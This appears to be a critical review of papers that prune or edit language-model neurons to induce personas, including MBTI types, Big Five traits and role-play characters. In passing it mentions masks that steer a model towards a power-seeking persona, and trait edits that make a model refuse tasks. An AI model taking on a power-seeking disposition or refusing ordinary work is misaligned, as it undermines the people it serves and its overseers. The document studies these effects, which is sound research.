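They don't define this ratio, but the natural reading is the share of weight positions at which one mask has a one and the other a zero. Two random masks that each keep a share $k$ of the weights would disagree at a share $2k(1-k)$ of positions, which is 48% when $k = 0.4$. If the real masks disagree at a share $d$, their Jaccard overlap is

$$J = \frac{2k-d}{2k+d}$$

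This gives an overlap of 0.97 between introversion and extraversion and 0.98 between intuition and sensing, where chance would give 0.25. If the ratio is instead a share of the kept weights, the overlap is still above 0.97.

The method finds nearly the same pruned network for introversion and extraversion, and the difference in behaviour comes from about 1% of positions, which is still on the order of 100 million weights in a 13-billion-parameter model. The two traits therefore don't have separate subnetworks in any ordinary sense. Ye and colleagues don't report how the shared part behaves on its own, which would be useful to know.

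They interpret the larger differences between the masks for introversion/extraversion and feeling/thinking as a sign that the model encodes those axes more strongly, which would explain why switches on the other two axes fail more often. But the masks also depend on the calibration texts. If the introverted and extraverted texts share less vocabulary than the intuitive and sensing texts do, their masks would differ more for that reason alone.

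To help the two weaker axes, Ye and colleagues lowered the sparsity in the MLP blocks from 0.6 to 0.3. The differences on those axes rose to 0.91% and 0.89%, and the number of successful types rose from 7 to 9. The improvement may have little to do with protecting particular axes, because the new setting also prunes less. The MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of the layer weights in Llama-2-13B, so if attention stayed at 0.6, the overall sparsity fell to about 40%. Pruning with Wanda at a uniform 40% had already succeeded for 11 types.

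Ye and colleagues also compared the models' activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At layer 25, the INFJ and INFP models had a similarity of 0.97 to each other but only 0.44 to the unmasked model. Most of what a mask does to the activations therefore seems to be common to both personas, which agrees with the evidence from the masks themselves. They argue that a switch succeeds only when the target persona is far enough from its neighbours in the upper layers. But the two pairs they list are both failures, with similarities of 0.99 and 0.97 at layer 39, and without a successful pair for comparison, we can't tell whether those figures are unusually high.

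The overlap between power-seeking and wealth-seeking masks is much lower:

| Method | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.400 |
| Sparse | 0.237 |
| Contrastive Wanda | 0.185 |
| Contrastive Sparse | 0.156 |

Ye and colleagues don't give the sparsity here, so the chance level of overlap is unknown. The sparsity can't be 40% for the contrastive masks, because two masks that each keep 60% of the weights must have an overlap of at least 0.2, and theirs is lower. At 60% sparsity, chance is 0.25, so the Wanda masks would overlap more than chance, the Sparse masks about as much as two random masks, and the contrastive masks less. At 80% sparsity, chance is 0.11, and all four would be above it.

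Either way, the figures are hard to reconcile with the MBTI ones. Ye and colleagues chose power and wealth because the two personas are similar, yet their plain masks overlap far less than the masks for introversion and extraversion. A different model, sparsity or definition might explain this, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

A plain Wanda mask for wealth-seeking uses only wealth-seeking texts, so its score shouldn't depend on which other persona is in the experiment. But on Llama-3-8B, it scored 64 on the wealth test when Ye and colleagues paired wealth-seeking with wealth-rejecting, and 56 when they paired it with power-seeking. They don't explain the gap, which is larger than any gain from contrastive pruning on that model's power and wealth tests.

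### Putting one layer's weights back

The restoration test is the paper's main causal evidence. Llama-3-8B's questionnaire answers score as ENFJ without a mask and as INFP with the INFP mask. Ye and colleagues then restored the pruned weights in one matrix at a time, leaving the mask on everywhere else. If the answers move back towards ENFJ, pruning that matrix must have contributed to the INFP result.

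They print three of the restorations. The unmasked scores below come from their experiment on mixing masks, which seems to use the same model:

| | I / E | S / N | T / F | P / J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 5 / 9 | 5 / 15 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 10 |
| Full INFP mask | 12 / 2 | 4 / 16 | 3 / 17 | 15 / 4 |
| Layer 0 attention matrix restored | 11 / 3 | 5 / 15 | 3 / 17 | 17 / 2 |
| Layer 3 MLP matrix restored | 9 / 5 | 8 / 12 | 9 / 11 | 6 / 13 |
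| Layer 25 MLP matrix restored | 10 / 4 | 5 / 15 | 4 / 16 | 9 / 10 |

ENFJ and INFP differ in their first and last letters, so those two axes should revert. Restoring the layer 25 matrix roughly does this. Perceiving/judging returns exactly to its unmasked score, introversion falls by two points, and the other axes move by one. Restoring the attention matrix, which helps determine which earlier words the model draws on, has little effect, and the largest change is away from ENFJ.

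Ye and colleagues describe the layer 3 matrix as disrupting the feeling/thinking axis, which moves by six points. But perceiving/judging moves by nine points and ends up further towards judging than in the unmasked model, and sensing/intuition moves by four points, away from both the masked and the unmasked scores. This looks more like a general disturbance than the return of one trait.

Ye and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks matter more than attention and report that restoring most attention layers changes almost nothing. Matrix size could explain part of the difference, since the MLP matrix in layer 3 has 3.5 times as many weights as the attention matrix in layer 0. The model has 224 such matrices, so the three in the table can't show how unusual layers 3 and 25 are.

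The test shows that the INFP score depends partly on the absence of weights outside the INFP subnetwork. It doesn't show that the subnetwork is necessary for INFP behaviour, because it restores only outside weights and keeps the subnetwork on throughout. The result fits Lambert's intuition that masking removes pushes towards other personalities, but it also fits the possibility that masking damages the model and restoring some weights makes it behave more like the original model. Restoring the same matrices under an INTJ mask, and under a mask computed from neutral text, would help to distinguish these explanations.

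A direct test of whether the INFP weights are necessary would switch them off and leave the rest on. At high sparsity this would probably just break the model, because the pruning rule keeps the most important weights in every row. A more practical test would start from the INFP mask and change only the weights where the INFP and ENFJ masks differ.

### Effects on general ability

Ye and colleagues also gave their MBTI-masked Llama-3-8B two standard tests. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text.

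| | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.378 | 0.675 |
| Wanda mask | 0.369 | 0.668 |
| Sparse mask | 0.362 | 0.653 |

Ye and colleagues describe the loss as at most 1.6%, though HellaSwag falls by 2.2 points under the Sparse mask. The bigger problem is the base model's low MMLU score, about 38%. Meta, which makes the Llama models, reports 66.6% for the same model with five worked examples in the prompt. Ye and colleagues don't describe their set-up, but the worked examples alone probably don't explain a gap of almost 29 points. Guessing would give 25%, so their unmasked model scores only about 13 points above chance, and the Sparse mask removes an eighth of that margin.

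They also don't report how sparse these masks are. They attribute the small loss to the remaining weights being untouched, but any Wanda mask leaves the remaining weights untouched, including the masks with which Xu and colleagues saw heavy losses.

### Controls and replication

None of these experiments includes a random mask or one computed from general text. The general-text control would be easy to run, because Wanda was designed to compute masks from such text. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-13B pruned this way to 50% sparsity still predicted text well, with a perplexity of 5.56, so a model pruned with a mask from web text should still be able to take all of the tests above. If that model also scored around 55% on power-seeking, the result would have nothing to do with power.

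The control could equally well support the paper. Kim and colleagues' mask scored 32.5 out of 100 on role-play when learned from generic instruction data, compared with 80.2 when learned from persona data. They used a different kind of mask, learned over many rounds, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it shows that the choice of text can make a large difference.

Ye and colleagues used a single random seed, which presumably also determined which calibration sentences they drew. Other draws might change which MBTI types succeed, so without testing them it is hard to say whether Sparse, which succeeded on 12 types, is really better than Wanda, which succeeded on 11.

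The paper received four reviews at ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted it. According to Hugging Face's *iclr 2026*, a dataset of the submissions, one reviewer rated it 4 out of 10, with a confidence of 2 out of 5, and listed among its strengths that a mask takes little computation. Ye and colleagues have published their code on GitHub, and a mask takes only minutes to compute, so anyone could easily add the missing controls. No other group appears to have published a replication yet.

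## Learning a mask for one character

A video game may have hundreds of characters, and running a full language model for each one takes a lot of compute. The designer often has only a short description of a character and no script. Kim and colleagues built Persona-Pruner for this situation. A larger model turns the description into training examples, and gradient descent then finds which of the smaller model's MLP neurons are unnecessary for playing that character.

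### From a description to training examples

Kim and colleagues start from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers. They first find the questions where the persona changes the answer, because many don't show character. For example, one of their personas is a 44-year-old financial analyst, whose character shows more in an answer about how the stock market works than in one about a lost bird looking for a home.

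For each question $q$, they run the model with the target persona's description in the prompt, and again with the descriptions of $r$ other personas. Each time they record the vector $h$ at the last token of the prompt in all $B$ layers. The question's score is the average cosine distance between the target's vectors and the others':

$$s(q) = \frac{1}{Br}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h^{(b)}_{P_j}(q),\, h^{(b)}_{P_{\text{target}}}(q)\big)\Big)$$

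They keep the 40% of questions with the highest scores. Without a mask, Llama-3.2-3B scored 84.86 out of 100 for role-play on the top 20 questions for each persona and 60.00 on random ones, so the filter finds questions that bring out character. They also use the filter to choose the questions for one of their two tests, which makes the scores on that test higher than they would be in ordinary conversation.

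In the second step, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rewrites the answers, with instructions to keep the information but use the persona's vocabulary, catchphrases and emotional tone. Each persona ends up with about 20,000 examples, whereas Ye and colleagues compute a mask from 128 texts.

### Passing gradients through a hard cut

Every MLP neuron has a score $z_i$, and the mask keeps the $k$ neurons with the highest scores in each layer:

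$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, according to *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so there are 229,376 scores to learn. The model's weights stay frozen. At 25% sparsity, the mask removes 2,048 neurons from every layer. Like Ye and colleagues' masks, it removes the same share of each layer, so it can't show which layers matter most for a persona.

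The scores are trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,\tilde a)}\big[-\log p_{\theta \odot M}(\tilde a \mid P, q)\big]$$

where $P$ is the persona's description, $q$ a question and $\tilde a$ the rewritten answer. The loss is low when the masked model finds the in-character answer probable.

Gradient descent adjusts each score according to how the loss changes when that score changes slightly. Here the loss usually doesn't change at all, because raising a score from 0.20 to 0.21, for example, leaves the mask as it was unless the neuron crosses the cut-off. The true slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the scores would never move.

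The usual way round this is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, described as a heuristic. The model runs with the hard mask of zeros and ones, but the slopes are computed as if $m_i$ were simply equal to $z_i$. If $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $r_i$ its row of $W_{\text{out}}$ and $y$ the output of the MLP block, then for one token

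$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = a_i \; r_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}$$

A neuron's score rises if its contribution makes the in-character answer more probable and falls if it makes the answer less probable. The same formula applies to neurons that are currently off, so they can come back. Take a layer with three neurons, of which the mask keeps two, and a step size of 0.5:

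| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | **0.50** | **0.30** | 0.20 |
| Estimated slope of the loss | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Score after | **0.55** | 0.25 | **0.40** |

Neuron 3 was off, but switching it on would have lowered the loss, so it replaces neuron 2.

The estimate is biased, meaning it differs systematically from the true gradient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that this can be acceptable because optimisation only needs a direction that lowers the loss. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the straight-through estimator gave a role-play score of 80.19, while two methods that replace the hard cut with a smooth one gave 75.77 and 68.55.

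Unlike the Wanda score, this procedure does take into account whether a neuron helps or hinders the persona's answers.

### Role-play after pruning

Kim and colleagues used two tests. RoleBench has ten known characters, such as James Bond, who all answer the same 20 questions. Alpaca-P, their own test, has ten invented people with 20 questions each, chosen by the filter described above. GPT-4o-mini, a model made by OpenAI, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the persona. The RoleBench scores were:

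| | Full model | Persona mask | Best rival | Persona mask, recovered | Best rival, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 25% off | 83.35 | 81.20 | 48.43 | 84.26 | 30.00 |
| Llama 3B, 50% off | 83.35 | 52.82 | 25.61 | 70.37 | 23.95 |
| Llama 8B, 25% off | 88.82 | 82.62 | 47.98 | 84.33 | 33.41 |
| Llama 8B, 50% off | 88.82 | 67.86 | 20.53 | 80.01 | 30.26 |

LLM-Pruner, a general-purpose pruning method, was always the best of the four alternatives. A "recovered" model is a pruned model whose remaining weights were trained further.

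The percentages refer to MLP neurons only. Switching off 25% of them cuts the 3B model from 3.213 to 2.684 billion parameters, or by 16%, and the prompted model still plays its character almost as well as before. Switching off half removes about a third of the parameters, and the prompted model's score drops by 30 points. These masks haven't identified a small fraction of the model that is enough for a persona, though one may exist.

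The results after recovery training are weaker evidence about the masks, because that training changes the weights. The comparison is also uneven, since Persona-Pruner's models were trained on in-character answers and the other methods' models on ordinary Alpaca answers, written in the voice of a helpful assistant. This difference probably explains why LLM-Pruner's score fell after recovery in three of the four rows. A fairer test would use the in-character examples for LLM-Pruner too, both for choosing what to prune and for recovery.

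Kim and colleagues also pruned half the MLP neurons of Qwen2.5-32B. The pruned model scored 83.10 on Alpaca-P, against 71.01 with LLM-Pruner. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, it scored 59.01, the best of the pruned models. They don't report the full model's score, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 83.3 for the base version, so the mask probably lowered the score by more than 20 points. The smaller models lost general ability too. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge with two-option questions, the 3B model fell from 76% to 71% at 25% sparsity and to 64% at 50%. Since guessing gives 50%, the larger cut removed almost half of the model's margin above chance.

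### How far to trust the judge

Kim and colleagues checked the automatic ratings against human rankings. Fifty participants ranked anonymous answers from the five pruning methods, and Persona-Pruner had the best average rank, 1.59, followed by LLM-Pruner with 2.59. The human and automatic rankings had a correlation of 0.87.

That agreement was fairly easy to reach, because some of the rivals performed very badly. On the 3B model at 25% sparsity, all 200 answers from one rival, SliceGPT, scored below 60, and in one printed example it repeats the question. Persona-Pruner had 13 answers below 60 and LLM-Pruner had 63, most of which sounded like a generic assistant. The participants never saw the full model's answers, so the ranking isn't evidence that the masked model plays a character nearly as well as the full model.

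Language models may be unreliable judges of finer differences. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaEval*, asked models which of several characters had spoken a line. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, while people averaged 90.8%, though the researchers had selected questions that a language model found hard. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) tested two models as judges of persona fidelity by having them give one overall score. On its harder Big Five benchmark, they scored 0.72 and 0.58 on a pairwise measure where guessing gives 0.5. Errors by the judge could explain the gap between 81.20 and 83.35 on RoleBench, but the gap between 81 and 48 is too big to explain that way.

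### A mask can teach as well as select

Masking raised the RoleBench score of Qwen2.5-3B from 45.51 to 80.89 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 68.79 to 84.33, so the masks did more than preserve what the full models already did. At 25% sparsity, all four masked models (two Llama, two Qwen) scored between 80 and 85, although the full models ranged from 45 to 89. The masks seem to make different models play a character in the same way, which probably comes from the 70B model that wrote the training answers.

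The sample answers also support this. Kim and colleagues print three from the masked 3B model, for a law student, a financial analyst and a tech entrepreneur, and all three begin "You know I'm". Each persona had its own mask, so this shared opening must come from something they have in common. The paper's figures for computation also suggest that the masked model's answers were around 40% shorter than the full model's.

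The choice of rewriter matters somewhat. When the 3B model rewrote the answers itself, the Alpaca-P score was 75.20 instead of 80.19. Leaving out the rewriting altogether mattered far more:

| Training examples | Alpaca-P score |
|---|---|
| Filtered questions, rewritten answers | 80.19 |
| Unfiltered questions, rewritten answers | 78.80 |
| Filtered questions, original answers | 39.36 |
| Unfiltered questions, original answers | 32.50 |

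The mask learned from the original answers did much worse on this test than LLM-Pruner, which doesn't use the persona and scored 70.64. The low score therefore doesn't show that the mask needs in-character text to find the persona's neurons. The prompt probably explains the result. Kim and colleagues say they used the role-play prompt throughout mask training. If this includes the ablation, the examples showed a model that had been told to be a financial analyst and answered like an assistant anyway, and the mask would have learned to make the model disregard its description. On this reading, the ablation shows that mask learning can strengthen or suppress role-play depending on the examples, as one would expect of a training method.

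Other work supports treating mask learning as a form of training. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that learned masks performed about as well as fine-tuning on a range of language tasks. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B until further fine-tuning stopped helping, then used the same data to learn a mask over its frozen weights. The mask raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 65.6, while a random mask lowered it to 58.8. When Kim and colleagues compared methods on the 8B model, their persona mask scored 81.86 on Alpaca-P, and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, scored 81.57.

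A mask can also hold a lot of new information. Choosing which quarter of 229,376 neurons to switch off can encode about 186,000 bits, or 23 kilobytes, which is more than twenty times the length of the financial analyst's description. Training may not use that capacity, but Kim and colleagues found that scores kept improving as they raised the number of examples from 10,000 to 40,000.

The same method can also find strong lottery tickets, which are subnetworks of random networks that perform well without any weight training. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, applied it to the individual weights of a random network and found a subnetwork that recognised images as well as ResNet-34, a larger network with trained weights. For this reason, *Break It Down* (2023) repeats its mask training on randomly initialised models as a control.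 A random language model would probably fail at role-play with any mask, so a more useful control would be to train a mask for an arbitrary habit, such as mentioning a colour in every answer. If that worked equally well, success with a persona would be little evidence that the model already had a separate part for that persona.

### Does each persona have its own neurons?

Kim and colleagues conclude that "distinct persona identities reside within distinct sub-networks of a foundation model". They have three pieces of evidence, all from the 3B model at 25% sparsity.

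The first is that one mask learned from all ten Alpaca-P personas together did worse on every persona than that persona's own mask. Kim and colleagues infer that separate subnetworks are necessary, but the full model plays all ten personas with a single set of weights and scores 84.86, higher than the separate masks' average of 80.19. Separate masks help only when a quarter of the neurons must be removed. Even then, we would expect a mask trained for one persona to beat a mask trained for ten, whether or not the model has separate parts for them. Kim and colleagues also don't say whether the shared mask got as much training on each persona as that persona's own mask did.

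Their second piece of evidence is that similar personas have similar masks. They computed the Jaccard overlap for each of the 45 pairs of personas and compared it with the similarity of the two descriptions, as measured by a separate language model. The correlation was 0.65 (0.645 in their conference slides), so similarity of description accounts for about 42% of the variation in overlap. They report $p < 0.001$, but this is probably too low if they used the standard test, because the 45 pairs come from only ten personas and aren't independent. Shuffling the descriptions among the personas many times, and counting how often the correlation is at least as high, would give a more reliable figure.

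The correlation is probably real, but it has a simple explanation. Two personas who both work in finance will get similar questions from the filter and similar answers from the rewriter, and masks trained on similar texts should overlap more. Dropping the filter lowered the score by only 1.4 points, so Kim and colleagues could give all the personas the same questions and see how much of the correlation remains.

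For the third piece of evidence, Kim and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, computed the 45 overlaps again and found a correlation of 0.99 with the first set. So if the analyst's and the entrepreneur's masks overlap more than most in one run, they also do so in the other. The correlation doesn't show whether the analyst's mask contains the same neurons in both runs.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose three personas have these masks in two runs:

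| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept, run 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Neurons kept, run 2 | 6, 7 | 7, 8 | 9, 10 |

In both runs, the masks for A and B have an overlap of one third and the other pairs have none. The correlation between the two sets of overlaps is 1, yet each persona's two masks share no neurons. Real masks at 25% sparsity can't differ this much, since any two must have an overlap of at least 0.5, but a persona's two masks could still overlap no more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

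A direct test would measure how much one persona's masks from different runs overlap, and compare that with chance and with the overlap between different personas' masks. Kim and colleagues don't report this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) measures a similar overlap for the parameters that change during reinforcement learning. With a different seed, about 60% of the changed parameters were the same, well above chance. Persona masks might be just as stable or more so. If they aren't, many neurons are presumably interchangeable, and no particular set of them belongs to the analyst.

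### The description stays in the prompt

In training and in every role-play test, the prompt casts the model as a user with a certain persona and describes that persona in full. With this prompt alone, the full 3B model scores 83.35 on RoleBench. Ye and colleagues offer a mask as a replacement for such a prompt, whereas Kim and colleagues use theirs alongside it. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show which neurons are sufficient for reading a description and acting on it, but not whether the remaining network has any leaning towards the character without the description.

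Kim and colleagues suggest that the mask "internalize[s] the target persona", and they cite the general benchmarks as evidence that the model hasn't merely overfitted to a fixed instruction. But a model can keep its score on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, whether the persona is in its neurons or only in its prompt, so that score can't show which is the case. Running each mask without the persona description would be a better test. If the analyst's mask still produced answers about portfolios and long-term investment, the mask would have to contain at least part of the persona.

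Another informative test would be to give the model one persona's mask and another's description, such as the analyst's mask with the law student's description. Neither the paper nor its appendices include this test. If the model plays the student as well as it does with the student's own mask, the masks preserve a general ability to play roles, and the differences between them hardly matter. If it scores lower, the analyst's mask has removed something required to play the student. The most striking result would be a law student who keeps comparing things to investments, because the mask would then be supplying the analyst's character despite the prompt. Kim and colleagues have released their code, and testing ten masks with ten descriptions would require only a hundred combinations.

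## Finding and editing the neurons that respond to a personality trait

The masks of Ye and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues switch off parts of the network. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) instead keep every weight and change the activations of chosen neurons while the model writes. They choose the neurons by comparing how often each one is active when the model plays, for example, an extravert and an introvert. Two papers from 2026 build on this method, called NPTI.

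### Questions that separate opposite personalities

The comparison needs questions that extraverts and introverts would answer differently. Deng and colleagues argue that ordinary questions, such as what someone does at the weekend, often get similar answers from both, so they had ChatGPT write dilemmas based on the behaviours in a 300-item personality questionnaire. In one, the respondent is at a social event with an influential person who could help their career, and has to say whether they would start a conversation.

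The resulting dataset, PersonalityBench, has 180,000 questions for finding neurons (36,000 for each Big Five trait) and about 450 more for testing. It also contains short descriptions of people at the high and low ends of each trait. Five students checked a sample of the questions, and a majority of them agreed that 90–99% of the questions, depending on the trait, would separate people with opposite personalities.

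### Comparing firing rates

The main model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It answers questions with a high-trait description in the prompt and with a low-trait one. For each neuron $i$, Deng and colleagues compute the share of the $n$ generated tokens on which the neuron "fires", meaning that its activation $a_i$ is above zero:

$$\text{Pr}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[a_i(t) > 0\big], \qquad \delta_i = \text{Pr}_i^{+} - \text{Pr}_i^{-}$$

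A neuron that fires on 62% of tokens in extraverted answers and 37% in introverted ones has $\delta = 0.25$. Neurons with $\delta$ above 0.10 go on the list for the high end of the trait, and those with $\delta$ below −0.10 go on the list for the low end.

In Llama, a neuron multiplies $a_i$ by a second number, also computed from its input, that can be positive or negative. The firing rate therefore measures how often a neuron is active but not which way it pushes the answer.

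Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, counted an average of 21,223 neurons for the high end of a trait and 22,140 for the low end. Together these are about 9.5% of the model's MLP neurons, ranging from 6% for conscientiousness to 13% for openness. The 10-point threshold is a compromise rather than a natural boundary. When Deng and colleagues lowered it and edited more neurons, trait scores rose gradually and fluency fell.

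### Boosting one list and silencing the other

To raise a trait, NPTI changes the activations as follows:

$$a_i' = \begin{cases} a_i + \gamma \, q_i \, f(\delta_i) & \text{if } \delta_i > 0.10 \\ \min(0, a_i) & \text{if } \delta_i < -0.10 \\ a_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad f(\delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal activation, and $\gamma$, which is 1.4 for Llama, sets the strength. The function $f$ gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference in firing rate. It is 0.38 at the threshold, 0.5 at a difference of 15 points and 0.97 at 50 points. To lower the trait, the method swaps the roles of the two lists.

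With three made-up neurons for extraversion, the rule works like this:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate, extraverted answers | 62% | 30% | 50% |
| Firing rate, introverted answers | 37% | 45% | 46% |
| $\delta$ | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| 95th percentile of activation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Activation before the edit | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After raising extraversion | 0.61 | 0 | 0.20 |
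| After lowering extraversion | 0 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

Neuron 1 ends up at 0.61, a level it would normally reach on fewer than 5% of tokens, although Deng and colleagues say that using the 95th percentile respects each neuron's upper bound. At $\gamma = 1.4$, the added amount alone exceeds a neuron's 95th percentile whenever its $\delta$ is above about 0.24. The edit also applies to every token, whatever the model is writing about.

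### How much the answers change

GPT-4o rated each test answer from 1 to 5 for the trait. For answers meant to show the low end, the rating is subtracted from 6, and the final score is the sum for the two directions. The maximum is therefore 10, but a method with no effect doesn't score zero. If the model gives the same answers in both directions, with a rating of $s$, the total is $s + (6 - s) = 6$. Zheng and colleagues' results confirm this, since an unedited Qwen model scored 5.99. The last column below shows how far each method gets from 6 to 10:

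| | Trait score | Variance | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-adjective prompt | 8.39 | 0.96 | 60% |
| Detailed prompt | 9.43 | 0.83 | 86% |
| Steering vector in one layer | 8.20 | 2.10 | 55% |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 0.49 | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 0.49 | 90% |

NPTI ties with a prompt that describes the trait in detail, which scored 9.35 when Zheng and colleagues ran it again. NPTI's advantage is that its scores are more consistent, with lower variance. It scored higher than the detailed prompt on neuroticism (9.92 against 9.54) and lower on openness (8.50 against 9.21). Human judges also found little difference, giving NPTI an average rank of 2.27 and the detailed prompt 2.32. On Mistral-7B, NPTI scored lower than the one-adjective prompt for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

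Still, this is good evidence that the neurons can influence the trait. Editing the same two lists in opposite directions produces opposite personalities, which general damage to the model couldn't explain. The edits are sufficient to produce the trait, but nobody has shown that the neurons are necessary, because NPTI always boosts one list while silencing the other. To test necessity, researchers could describe an extravert in the prompt, silence only the extraversion neurons, and see whether the answers were still extraverted.

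The number of listed neurons in a layer also poorly predicts the effect of editing that layer. Most of the listed neurons are in the later layers, but when Deng and colleagues edited a single layer or five neighbouring ones, edits to the middle layers had the largest effect. Editing all the layers worked better than editing any single layer or group of five.

NPTI did much worse in an outside test. Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, turned a 44-item Big Five questionnaire into interview questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had a GPT model score the answers from 1 to 5. Varying NPTI's strength moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. The unedited model already scored 4.24, so NPTI could make it less agreeable but not more. Their own method, which adds weight changes learned in fine-tuning, covered 1.1 to 4.9. One possible reason for NPTI's weaker result is that the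 test questions in PersonalityBench closely resemble the ones used to find the neurons, while the questionnaire items don't.

Sun, Baek and Kim also set all five traits at once. The correlation between the intended and measured levels was 0.43 for NPTI, 0.83 for prompting and at most 0.65 for their own method. Conflicting edits may partly explain NPTI's low correlation. Based on Zheng and colleagues' counts, about a third of the agreeableness neurons would also be on another trait's list if the five lists were independent.

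### What the edits cost in reasoning

Deng and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both tested the edited model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. Both used NPTI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the unedited model solved 77.9% and 75.4% of the problems respectively. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| | Raised, Deng and colleagues | Raised, Zheng and colleagues | Lowered, Deng and colleagues | Lowered, Zheng and colleagues |
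|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.8 | −17.6 | −4.1 | −66.0 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.3 | −5.2 | −1.9 | −29.3 |
| Extraversion | −1.2 | −14.6 | −3.4 | −60.3 |
| Agreeableness | −1.1 | −15.1 | −3.2 | −33.2 |
| Neuroticism | −2.4 | −27.6 | −0.5 | −15.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −16.0 | −2.6 | −40.8 |

In Zheng and colleagues' test, the model with lowered openness solved only 9% of the problems. In Deng and colleagues' test, it solved 74%.

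The two sets of results differ hugely in size but have the same pattern. When the edits lower a trait, both groups find the largest loss for openness, followed by extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism. The edits are therefore probably similar, and the difference in size probably comes from how each group ran the test. Deng and colleagues followed the settings in Llama's official documentation. Zheng and colleagues don't describe their prompt or how they extracted the final answers.

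A third result, from *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the smaller losses. Wei, Li and colleagues edited similar neurons and also followed the official settings. Their unedited model solved 78.8% of the problems, and the edited versions solved between 69.3% and 79.8%, with an average of about 75%. Lowering openness again did the most harm. Editing therefore does seem to reduce how many problems a model solves, but an average loss of 41 points may be specific to one test set-up.

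Some of the lost points may also reflect the changed personality rather than damaged ability. Wei and colleagues report that a model with lowered openness may refuse to take part in a task, as a closed-minded person might. Deng and colleagues found that raising neuroticism made the model's explanations anxious and unsure, and that raising conscientiousness made them more detailed. A wrong answer on GSM8K could therefore be a failed calculation, a refusal or a careless guess. Sorting wrong answers this way would show how much the edits damage reasoning.

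Zheng and colleagues suggest that lowering traits causes larger losses because the model has to suppress its usual way of responding. Neuroticism fits this explanation, because the assistant is usually calm and raising neuroticism caused larger losses than lowering it. But none of the three groups reports the effect of applying the same edit to randomly chosen neurons. If changing 43,000 random neurons did as much harm, the losses would be weak evidence of a link between personality and reasoning.

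The losses were smaller on questions with short answers. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, Zheng and colleagues found that scores fell 5.1 points when NPTI raised traits and 6.5 points when it lowered them. On HotpotQA, which requires combining two or more facts, the average changed by less than 2 points. A mathematics solution is longer, so the edit has more chances to introduce an error.

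### Selecting fewer neurons

Zheng and colleagues suspected that many of NPTI's neurons had little to do with personality. Their method, DPN-LE, uses only 1,000 questions per trait. It records each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. Here the activation is the full product of the neuron's two numbers, so its sign does matter.

For each neuron, they compute the difference $s_i$ between its mean activation on high-trait and low-trait prompts. They also compute Cohen's $d$, which divides that difference by the typical spread:

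$$s_i = \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}, \qquad d_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big((\sigma_i^{+})^2 + (\sigma_i^{-})^2\big)}}$$

DPN-LE selects a neuron if $|d_i|$ is above 0.8 and $|s_i|$ is among the largest 0.5% in its layer. Suppose that in some layer this second condition requires a difference of at least 0.5:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, high-trait prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
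| Mean, low-trait prompts | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Difference $s$ | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Selected? | No, difference too small | Yes | No, too variable |

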